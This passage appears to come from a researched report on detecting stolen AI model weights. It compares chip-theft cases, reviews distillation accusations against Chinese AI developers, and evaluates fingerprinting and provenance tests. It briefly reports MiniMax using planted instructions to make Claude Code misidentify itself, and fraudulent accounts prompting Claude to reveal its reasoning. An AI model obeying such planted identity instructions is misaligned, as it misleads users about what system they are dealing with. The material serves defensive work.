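Nobody has said publicly exactly what NXP lost. NRC reported that the hackers were mainly after chip designs and moved large amounts of data. NXP disclosed the breach in its annual reports and said it expected no material effect on its business, but stolen chip designs could help a competitor for years without affecting the owner's accounts. Innovation Origins reported that the same group also hit seven Taiwanese chip companies.

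Chimera could have stayed in the chipmaker's network longer if it had not also hacked the airline. Airlines hold booking records, which a spy might use to track people, so the group had probably been given a second job unrelated to chips. An intruder's other work can expose the theft, but the owner of the stolen technology can't influence when that happens.

### Two chip thefts that monitoring caught

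Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 2025 it found that employees had leaked secrets about its 2-nanometre process, its newest way of making chips. The news site Parameter reports that the company's monitoring picked up suspicious patterns of data access in July. TSMC said in August that routine monitoring had detected unauthorised activity.

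The recipient was a supplier, the Japanese chipmaking equipment company Tokyo Electron. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese branch. Prosecutors said that between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025 he asked former colleagues for TSMC's secrets, to help his new employer win orders for its etching machines, and that the colleagues photographed the material. If that is right, the oldest copying went unnoticed for up to two years. But an engineer has to open a document to photograph it, and the company can log that.

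On 27 April 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to 10 years in prison, according to Taipei Times (2026). Two TSMC engineers got three and two years, and another employee got six years. A Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended sentence of 10 months, according to Taiwan News. The court also fined Tokyo Electron's branch NT$150 million, about $4.8 million. It suspended the fine on conditions that include paying TSMC NT$100 million, according to t.media. All the defendants could appeal. This was the first case against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act.

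Google's monitoring caught the engineer accused of sending phone-processor secrets to Iran. San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google* says she allegedly moved hundreds of files to a messaging service, into channels named after herself, her husband and her sister. Prosecutors say that after Google cut off her access, the couple spent months photographing hundreds of screens. Google could see the transfers, but not photographs of files already on personal devices. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* reports that, to stop photography at work, Google makes engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside phones and computers aren't allowed.

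### Samsung's recipe in a notebook

The theft from Samsung took longer to surface than any of these, largely because of how it was done. In September 2016 an engineer called Park allegedly copied by hand the steps for making Samsung's 18-nanometre memory chips onto 12 pages of notes, and carried them out of the building. Software could not have logged the copying, though it might have recorded that he had opened the document. Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won, over $1 billion, on the technology.

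South Korean prosecutors began investigating in January 2024, more than seven years later, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. The investigation followed the discovery that the technology had gone to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese chipmaker that had hired several former Samsung employees. It isn't clear who made that discovery. Prosecutors indicted ten people in December 2025.

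Jeon, who had overseen CXMT's spending on equipment, denied everything at the first trial and was sentenced to seven years. On appeal Jeon confessed and testified in another case, and in October 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced the sentence to five years. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal* reports Jeon's claim that CXMT's chief executive had threatened to report the company's Korean staff to their own government unless they brought him Samsung's recipes. According to Jeon, the chief executive also said he had contacts who could check whether the information was genuine. Jeon had a motive to blame somebody else. But if the claim is true, CXMT may have had another source who knew Samsung's process, and Samsung may have more than one leak to find.

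Park is the subject of an Interpol notice and hasn't stood trial. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* reports that Kim, another former Samsung employee at CXMT, was sentenced to seven years in February 2025, had the term reduced to six on appeal, and received a longer sentence in April 2026 after the Supreme Court ordered a retrial. Korea JoongAng Daily gives the latest term as six years and four months.

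### The first signs compared

The table sorts the cases by the first thing that made anybody suspect a theft.

| First sign | Case | Age of the copying at the first sign | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Valeo: code on a shared screen | About a year | German investigation and conviction |
| Colleague or manager | Waymo: staff leaving to join Levandowski | 6 to 9 months | Google's forensic search |
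| Colleague or manager | Apple: Zhang's resignation meeting | Days | Network logs, camera footage and his admission |
| Colleague or manager | Apple: Chen seen taking photographs | At most about 7 months | Files on his own devices |
| Another victim | NXP: Transavia's investigation | Up to two years or more | Fox-IT's investigation |
| Authorities, probably | Samsung: prosecutors' inquiry into CXMT | More than 7 years | Court rulings and Jeon's confession |
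| Monitoring | TSMC: suspicious access to data | Weeks to about two years | Guilty verdicts, open to appeal |
| Monitoring | Google: transfers to a messaging service | Unclear | Nothing yet; prosecutors have charged three people |

The first sign of theft came from colleagues or managers in three of the eight cases, from monitoring in two, and from an accident, another victim and, probably, the authorities in one each. Waymo's own public post would make its case a second accident, so the count depends on how carefully one reconstructs the dates. Although an accident wasn't the first sign in Waymo's case, it did provide the company's best evidence that Uber was using the files.

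The colleagues and managers mostly saw behaviour rather than stolen material. Their suspicions were useful because the company could search one person's records, which is much easier than searching everyone's. Apple did this within days of Zhang's meeting. Waymo took until about October to find Levandowski's downloads from the previous December, though his resignation alone would have justified the same search.

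These proportions don't carry over to thefts in general. All the cases except NXP's reached a court, and NXP's is well known because a newspaper investigated it. Owners sue, and prosecutors bring charges, when they have a suspect and enough evidence. A company that catches an employee leaving with files and gets them back may never tell anyone, so monitoring probably catches a larger share than two in eight. Spies working from abroad rarely end up in court, and neither do suspicions that turn out to be wrong. Eight cases is also a very small sample, and they weren't chosen at random. Mint, citing the data provider Lex Machina, reports that about 1,500 trade-secret cases were filed in US federal courts in 2025 alone.

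### Which of these routes would work for model weights

An engineer can recognise a circuit drawing or a source file on sight, but not a weight file, because it contains only numbers that look much like those from any other model. If a former employee of an AI developer shared his screen with the stolen weights open, his old colleagues would probably notice nothing. They might recognise the training code, a configuration file or a folder with an internal project name. Developers can make recognition a little more likely by using distinctive names inside these files, though a thief can change them.

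A misdirected email is also less likely to reveal a theft of model weights. Uber had to send its drawings to a company that could manufacture its board, and that company also worked for Waymo. The nearest equivalent for weights is a cloud host that rents machines to both the developer and the thief. Its staff could see both copies without noticing a connection. They would need the developer's hashes for comparison and permission to examine another customer's files, which the host may have promised never to do.

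Photographs and handwritten notes don't threaten weights, because copying a trillion-parameter model would take 200 million photographs if each captured 5,000 numbers. Notes are a serious threat to training methods, as Samsung's 12 pages suggest, so a colleague who sees somebody photographing documents should report it. For weights, a colleague is more likely to notice plans for a theft than the copying itself. The search that follows should include every external drive. Copying two terabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes about five and a half hours, so an eight-hour connection like Levandowski's would be long enough.

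Transavia's warning would have worked just as well if the hackers had been stealing model weights, because it depended on detecting the intruders, whatever they took. But it also depended on Fox-IT's investigators being able to link the IP addresses to NXP. If a developer rents its machines, such a warning may go to the host instead, as might an FBI notice. The developer can ask its host for fixed IP addresses registered in the developer's name, with a security contact that anyone can look up.

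Discovering a theft after seven years, as happened in the Samsung case, would be almost useless for model weights, because better models would have replaced the stolen one long before. But a stolen training method could still be in use in the thief's latest models.

Access monitoring should work better for model weights than for chip designs. Hundreds of engineers may have good reason to open a circuit drawing, but very few accounts need to read a complete set of weights, so an alert on every full read would produce few false alarms. TSMC reportedly caught its engineers by detecting unusual access to data. The same check on weight files wouldn't depend on how the thief planned to get them out, but it would miss a copy of the disk that bypassed the logging system.

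## What a rival's similar abilities show

An AI developer usually sees only the answers that a rival's model gives. If they resemble its own model's answers, the developer may suspect that the rival has its weights. To prove that, it would have to show that the resemblance came from its own model and that the rival copied the weights, not just the answers. The accusations that American developers and agencies made against Chinese companies in 2025 and 2026 are about copied answers.

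### Other ways to end up with a similar model

| Explanation | How it produces a likeness | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The rival trained its model on the developer's outputs | Accounts that sent huge numbers of similar requests |
| Shared public data | Both companies trained on the same web pages, books and code | A web search for the shared text or mistake |
| Published methods | The rival followed papers that anyone can read | Publication dates |
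| Hired staff | Former employees know what worked and what failed | Career histories, and the logs of people who left |
| Same open-weight base | Both companies altered a model that a third one published | The base model's own answers |
| Independent progress | Several teams solve the same problem at about the same time | Other companies' models from the same months |
| Forwarding | The rival's service passes its users' questions to the developer's model | The developer's own request logs |

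Several of these explanations can apply at once. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it appeared to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI had shown four months earlier that such a model was possible, and DeepSeek published its own method. OpenAI also suspected distillation, but it didn't claim that DeepSeek had its weights, and R1's abilities were no reason to think so.

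Anthropic says it has caught two companies forwarding questions to its model, Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises Anthropic's claim that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, secretly sent some customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 questions in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with users who reached its models through certain outside tools. If Anthropic is right, someone comparing Kimi with Claude at that time could have found identical answers because Claude had written both.

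A developer can test whether a rival's service is forwarding questions to the developer's own model by asking the service a question containing a made-up word, then searching the developer's request logs for that word. If the rival publishes its weights, running them on a separate machine also rules out forwarding.

### How much a likeness should change the developer's mind

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular rival has its weights, and the rival then releases a new model. How much the developer should change its estimate depends on how likely the same release would be without a theft. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

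| Observation | Chance of seeing it if the rival has the weights | Chance if it doesn't | Chance of theft afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar benchmark scores | 95% | 60% | 1.6% |
| The same rare mistake, if the rival can't have distilled the model | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |
| The same rare mistake, if there is a 5% chance that it did | 95% | 2.6% | 27% |

The last row covers the case where distillation passes on the mistake half the time. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the rival distilled the developer's model, finding the same mistake raises the chance of theft to only about 4%. So even a striking similarity is weak evidence of stolen weights when distillation is a realistic alternative.

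### Benchmark scores and names

Similar benchmark scores are weak evidence of theft, mainly because every leading company is trying to raise them. High scores also make agreement unavoidable, since two models that each answer 98% of a test's questions correctly must both be right on at least 96% of them, whoever built them. Comparing the models' mistakes is more useful, though unrelated models share many of those too. Researchers who compared hundreds of language models in 2025 found that on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

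A model that identifies itself as another company's product may only have picked up the name from web text. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, and many people took this as a sign of copying. A year earlier, Google's Gemini had identified itself as a model from the Chinese company Baidu when users asked in Chinese, but few people concluded that Google had stolen from Baidu.

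The name a model gives itself can also hide a theft, because an operator can instruct a model to use any name. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports that another Chinese developer, MiniMax, used planted instructions to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. A thief running stolen weights would probably do the same.

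### Rare mistakes and unpublished material

A mistake that two models share is better evidence of theft the rarer it is, unless both models learned it from the same source. In 2025 Australian researchers traced the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" partly to 1950s papers in which scanning software had merged two columns of text. They found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic reproduced it, most likely because both companies had trained on the same web pages. Before a developer treats a mistake as unique to its model, it should search the web for the mistake and ask several unrelated models the question that produced it.

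Identical unusual outputs, such as the same odd variable name in a long program or the same invented quotation, need the same checks and repeated tests. Anyone who compares thousands of answers will find a few strange coincidences, so the developer should choose its questions before it looks at the rival's answers. It should save the answers with their dates, since the rival can change its model at any time.

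Reproducing unpublished material, such as a passage from a private dataset or the answer to an internal test question, is stronger evidence because the rival can't have found it on the web. A planted false entry, like those Google used against Bing, works the same way. But private material can have more than one owner. Mercor, for example, supplies several competing developers, so two models could be trained on the same expert's work without either company having copied the other.

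The developer can then search its request logs to see whether anyone ever got the material from its model. Distillation mostly passes on what the distiller asked about, so if the rival's model can produce something obscure that nobody requested, copied weights or a stolen dataset become more likely explanations.

### The ancient characters in Llama3-V

A case from 2024 had nearly all of this evidence. In late May, a small student team, two of them at Stanford, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, and said it had cost less than $500 to train. Within days, users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the company ModelBest had published earlier that month. The code and settings were almost the same apart from changed names.

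MiniCPM's developers had trained their model to read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of texts written more than 2,000 years ago in characters that few people can read. They had scanned and labelled the images themselves and hadn't released them or announced that the model could read the slips, but Llama3-V could also read the slips.

The developers then tested several models on 1,000 images of these characters. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave exactly the same answer 87% of the time, while every other pair had no answers in common. Some of the other models were also built on Meta's Llama 3, so the shared base couldn't explain the match. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 that both misread. If their mistakes had been independent, they would both have misread about 46. Some images are hard for anybody, which could account for part of the difference. But the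 figures also imply that both models gave the same wrong answer for about 118 images.

The match in private abilities is very hard to explain without copying. On its own, it doesn't quite prove that the students used the weights, because they could in theory have shown MiniCPM thousands of pictures of bamboo slips and trained on its answers, though they had no reason to. Both models were available for download, so MiniCPM's developers could also compare the weights. They reported that Llama3-V behaved like MiniCPM with a little random noise added. In early June, two of the three students apologised and withdrew the model, saying that the third had written the code.

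MiniCPM's weights were public, so the students didn't have to break in to pass off somebody else's work as their own. The same test would work on a rival's model with unpublished weights, as long as the developer can send it images.

### The distillation accusations of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Press reports said that OpenAI and Microsoft had blocked suspicious accounts the previous year, but OpenAI published no records. In September, in material accompanying a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged, however, that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written. If that is true, some likeness to OpenAI's models would have appeared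 without deliberate distillation.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, and such text is good training material for a reasoning model.

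Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests, and the infrastructure they used, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It also matched the details of some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of this evidence depended on the companies' models resembling Claude.

These records can show that somebody collected Claude's answers, but not what the answers contributed to a finished model. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company couldn't quantify them precisely. The three companies hadn't replied to Fox when it published. Fortune (2026) contrasted the accusation with the industry's ordinary use of distillation, which Anthropic calls widespread and legitimate. Anthropic objected to the false accounts and the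 breach of its terms.

The White House science office, led by Michael Kratsios, followed on 23 April with a memo saying that the government had information about industrial-scale campaigns run mainly from China. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memo's description of tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which hide the real customer. The office claimed only that the resulting models seem comparable on select benchmarks, not that they match the originals in general. China's embassy called the accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reports.

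In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several researchers objected, citing the lack of public evidence and K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wouldn't confirm the accusation, though he had a commercial interest in supporting it (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

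### The September advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies listed the American models that each company had used, and repeated the accusation about Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

The advisory is more specific than the memo, but it contains no logs, account records or samples of training data. Some of its dates are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period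 they give. The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published.

All the signs that the agencies tell developers to look for are in the developers' own records. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. OpenAI's method is similar. According to Semafor, the company told Congress in February that it looks for users who score its models' answers, try to extract the models' reasoning, or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

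The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish, such as intercepted messages about a training run. But they also repeat a detail that Anthropic published in February, that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so the advisory isn't fully independent of Anthropic's post. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the claim that the Chinese government was likely aware is also an inference without direct evidence.

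China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day, calling the accusations baseless and describing distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American companies on Chinese models, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The statement defends the practice more than it denies that the six companies did it. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Four of the companies, including Moonshot, didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

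Two days after the advisory, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of using Claude without authorization, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, which weren't on the agencies' list. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, from over 3,500 accounts. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that all the accounts used the same prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, which let Anthropic treat them as one operation. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* says this doesn't make the Chinese models copies of Claude, and that some experts doubt distillation alone can explain how quickly they are improving.

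*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, after finding related activity by more than 15,000 users and linking a core group to people associated with Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that Moonshot had previously denied building its models by distillation.

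These developer disclosures all rest on the companies' own monitoring. An October report by The Information is closer to an outside signal because it cites people with direct knowledge. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* repeats that report's claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek model relied heavily on OpenAI's newest model. Nobody has published records that would confirm the claim, and IBTimes UK points out that similar outputs alone wouldn't confirm it.

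### Why the likeness comes late or never

A rival's model can't raise suspicion before its release, but Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while MiniMax was still training the model. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic now says it often bans distillers' accounts within two hours of a campaign starting.

How long the owner of stolen weights must wait for a model to compare with its own depends on what the thief wants. Llama3-V appeared about nine days after the model it copied, but its makers changed little and wanted attention. If a company copied weights in January, retrained them for five months and released the result in June, the owner would have nothing to compare until then, and the usual 90 days of logs would no longer cover the theft. Retraining may also remove some of the mistakes the two models share.

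A government that secretly uses stolen weights to write hacking tools or sift intercepted messages has no public product to compare with the owner's model, so the owner may never get this signal.

A thief can also run the stolen model on its own machines to generate millions of answers, then train a new model on them. The new model would look distilled, but the owner's logs would contain no unusual requests. A developer that sees this pattern should check who has read its weight files. The lack of unusual requests is only weak evidence of theft, because the rival may have collected answers through resellers and cloud providers that hide the customer, as Chinese companies reportedly do. If the rival's weights are available, the developer can also test whether they were derived from its own.

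## Testing whether a suspect model derives from one's own

A developer that finds a suspicious file, or a rival's model that resembles its own too closely, can test where that model came from. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the problem as determining whether someone made the suspect model by altering the weights of the developer's base model or trained it independently from scratch. Besides fine-tuning and quantisation, the alterations can include pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, and merging, which combines several models' weights.

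A positive result doesn't prove theft. Miqu derived from Llama 2, but Mistral was entitled to use Llama 2. The test can show that the suspect model was built from the base model's weights, but only the developer's records can show whether anyone had permission to use them.

The developer can run a white-box test on a leaked model as soon as it has downloaded the file. A rival won't hand over its weights, so testing a commercial product this way usually takes a court order or an independent examiner. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) suggests giving a trusted third party temporary access to both models. Without such access, the developer has to run a black-box test. Some services return the probability of each possible next token along with the text, which Hu and colleagues call grey-box access.

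Most tests look for natural fingerprints, features that training leaves in any model. These tests need no preparation, so they also work on models stolen years ago. An implanted mark can be easier to recognise, but the developer has to add it before the theft.

### Lining up the weights

The simplest white-box test compares the two models' weights directly. If both models contain a matrix with the same dimensions, say with a million entries, the tester pairs the entries by position and computes the correlation across all the pairs. The correlation is 1 if the matrices match perfectly and around 0 if their entries are unrelated.

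Independently trained models start from different random numbers, so the correlation between their corresponding weight matrices should be close to 0. For matrices with 1,000,000 entries, it will typically differ from 0 by chance by about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. A correlation of 0.005 would be surprising, and shared weights are the only plausible explanation for one of 0.99. A large model has hundreds of such matrices on which to repeat the test.

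Quantising hardly affects this result, although it changes every hash. If the weights roughly follow a bell curve, the simple 4-bit method described earlier adds a rounding error about 9% as large as the typical weight, so the correlation falls only from 1 to about 0.996.

Further training affects it more. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 2 with models that other people had made from it, using cosine similarity, which is close to correlation when the numbers average about zero. The score was 0.998 for a model fine-tuned on 5 million tokens, 0.93 after 13 billion and 0.51 after 700 billion. A score of 0.51 is far higher than chance would produce, but it barely passes the paper's threshold of 0.5 for calling two models related.

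The score also depends on how testers align the numbers. Tang and colleagues report a score of 0.9996 for WizardMath, one of these Llama 2 derivatives. The SELF paper reproduces an earlier study's score of 0.025 for a model of the same name, supposedly with the same method. Neither paper explains the difference. The earlier testers may have handled a changed vocabulary table differently, since a few added rows can shift everything after them. A developer that gets a low score should therefore check the alignment before clearing the suspect model.

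Two models' weights can also correlate because the models share an ancestor, such as Llama 2. In that case, the developer can subtract the ancestor's public weights from both models and correlate what remains. If the suspect's maker worked independently, the remaining changes should have little in common, though similar training might produce a small correlation. The correlation will be much higher if the suspect contains the developer's changes.

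Direct comparison fails when the matrices no longer have the same shape. Tang and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 pruned from 7 billion parameters to 1.3 and 2.7 billion, and the score was at most 0.03, about the same as for unrelated models.

### When the rows have moved

The million-entry test also fails if somebody has reordered the rows. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so a program can shuffle a matrix's rows and rearrange the neighbouring matrices to match without changing the model's answers. This can happen innocently, because some programs that convert Llama models between file formats rearrange rows in the attention matrices, which help the model decide which earlier words matter. Tang and colleagues found that reordering all the units cut the direct score between two otherwise identical models to between 0.04 and 0.09.

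Singular values solve this problem. They measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along each of its main directions, and shuffling the rows or columns doesn't change them. Here is a tiny example with two rows:

| | Original | Rows swapped |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Second row | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Singular values | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |

The entries of these two matrices correlate at −0.67, so an entry-by-entry test would find no relationship, but their singular values are identical. Small changes to the weights also change the singular values only slightly, because no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of the matrix of weight changes.

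The SELF method multiplies pairs of attention matrices to get products whose singular values, or eigenvalues (a related set of numbers), stay the same when the weights are reordered. It takes the 256 largest of each from the first eight layers, for a total of 4,096 numbers per model, and adds up the differences between the two models' lists. A low total suggests that the models are related.

The designers tried this on Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with 7 billion parameters. Quantised copies were at most 0.016 from their originals. Public models derived from the two by fine-tuning or pruning were at most 21 away, the most distant being a version of Qwen that Alibaba had trained further on a large amount of code. Ten unrelated models were at least 34 away.

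The designers then set the limit at 24, between the two groups. Because they chose it after seeing the distances, the lack of errors is partly a result of that choice. In another comparison, a heavily pruned relative of Llama 2 scored 23.25, just inside the limit. A developer should set its limit on one collection of models and measure the error rate on another.

Ten unrelated models are also too few to show that false positives are rare. Each was compared with two targets, making 20 comparisons. A test that wrongly flagged 10% of unrelated models would still have about a 12% chance of flagging none in 20 independent comparisons.

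### Comparing what happens inside the models

Another group of tests compares the two models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces, on the same texts. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the models agree on which texts are similar to each other. It works even when the two models' lists have different lengths.

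CKA can be badly wrong when it compares long lists of numbers from only a few texts. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 8,192 numbers for each of 200 imaginary texts, and their CKA score was 0.976. A corrected formula lowered it to 0.001.

But the correction doesn't make the test reliable for real models. Seven pretrained models that Tang and colleagues treated as unrelated scored between 0.61 and 0.80 when compared with each other. Models trained on similar text learn to group texts in similar ways, even without copying. One small Qwen model was slightly closer to an older and larger Qwen model than to its own fine-tuned version.

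Tang and colleagues then compared six methods on 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and quantised models. They tested 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as a match. Their own method, TrFP, is last in the table. It measures how strongly each layer changes the representation, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the representation has moved in total.

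| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, entry by entry | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Products of weights that reordering doesn't change | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Representations at one layer | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Responses to sets of concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Shifts in attention when a word changes | 100% | 71.4% |
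| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |

The PCS row leaves out seven quantised models because PCS couldn't read their format. REEF detected every related pair only because it flagged every pair, so a detection rate reported without a false positive rate doesn't show whether a test can tell related models from unrelated ones.

The 0.5 threshold is unfair to some of these methods. In Tang and colleagues' tests, AttnDiff gave related pairs an average score of 0.988 and unrelated pairs 0.751, so a higher threshold would probably have prevented many of its errors. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method, reported a wider gap, with scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families. It isn't clear why the results differ so much. A developer would be unwise to adopt either paper's threshold without first trying the method on models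 whose history it knows.

TrFP's results need the same check because its designers ran the comparison. The 672 unrelated pairs come from only seven families, which can be paired in 21 ways, so they are far from 672 independent trials. The absence of false positives is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. TrFP gave related models average scores of 0.9996 after fine-tuning, 0.91 after pruning, 0.88 after quantisation and 0.81 after merging.

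Tests can also differ in which models they count as relatives of a merged model. FuseLLM started from Llama 2's weights, and its makers trained it to imitate the outputs of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. AttnDiff scored it at about 0.8 and 0.79 against those two, which AttnDiff's designers considered a success because both models had contributed to FuseLLM. Direct comparison gave 0.9997 for Llama 2 and practically zero for the others. The second result is more useful to a developer that wants to know who has its weights, since OpenLLaMA's and MPT's weights never went into FuseLLM.

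### Testing through prompts alone

If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the tester has to compare its answers with those of the base model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, treat this as a hypothesis test. They assume that the suspect is no closer to the base model than to unrelated models, and reject that assumption only if its answers match the base model's more often than chance can explain.

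The procedure has four steps:

- Write many short random prompts, leaving out those with an obvious continuation. Nearly every model will continue "To be or not to" in the same way.
- Give each prompt to the suspect, the base and several control models, which are similar in purpose and ability but unrelated to the suspect. Record only the first token of each answer.
- Count how often the suspect's token matches that of the base and that of each control.
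- Conclude that the suspect derives from the base only if it matches the base significantly more often than it matches every one of the controls.

Suppose the suspect matches the base on 80 of 100 prompts, and unrelated models match at a rate of 60%. The number of matches for an unrelated model then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The suspect is about four standard deviations above the expected 60 matches, and an unrelated model would match on at least 80 prompts about once in 60,000 tries.

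The 60 is usually also measured, on the same 100 prompts, so it could be a little low. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers reduces the gap to about three standard deviations, which would occur by chance about 1 time in 1,000. That is still strong evidence if the controls are suitable.

### How controls and repeated tests undo the result

Suppose the base and the suspect are both specialised for programming, but the tester used general chat models as controls. The calculation was correct, but it compared the suspect with the wrong models, because 60 matches may be normal for a chat model while unrelated programming models might agree with each other on 78. Compared with those programming models, a suspect with 80 matches is only half a standard deviation above average, and an unrelated model would reach 80 more than a third of the time.

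The test can also miss a real relationship if, unknown to the tester, a control derives from the base. That control will match the suspect about as often as the base does, so the test won't find a significant difference.

Nikolić and colleagues measured how much the test's accuracy depends on the controls. They collected two groups of models from Hugging Face, over 600 in total, the largest with 4 billion parameters. With all the available pretrained models as controls and 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the reported relationships were real in one group and fewer than 10% in the other, which contained many specialised models.

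Using more prompts reduces random error, which also lets the test detect small similarities unrelated to copying, such as those caused by shared training data. Nikolić and colleagues found that about 95% of the relationships the test reported were real with up to 1,000 prompts, but that this share fell as they added more.

Those figures come from searching through all the candidate parents for each suspect. A developer usually wants to check only one candidate, its own model. In that easier version of the test, nearly all the reported relationships were real, and the test found about as many as before.

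A developer that tests many suspects can still accuse somebody wrongly. If a test wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models and the developer runs it on 50 of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the test wrongly flags 1.5%, the chance is still 53%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developer could lower the false positive rate for each suspect to 0.05/50, or 1 in 1,000. The suspect with 80 matches would then be borderline if the 60 came from the same 100 prompts.

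The same problem occurs when an investigator compares one suspect with many possible parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests all the candidates together. It checks whether any candidate is unusually close to the suspect compared with the rest, sets the closest one aside as a likely ancestor, and repeats this until none of the remaining models stands out. In trials with 455 models of up to 3 billion parameters, when two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the program found both 96% of the time and named 2.1 models on average.

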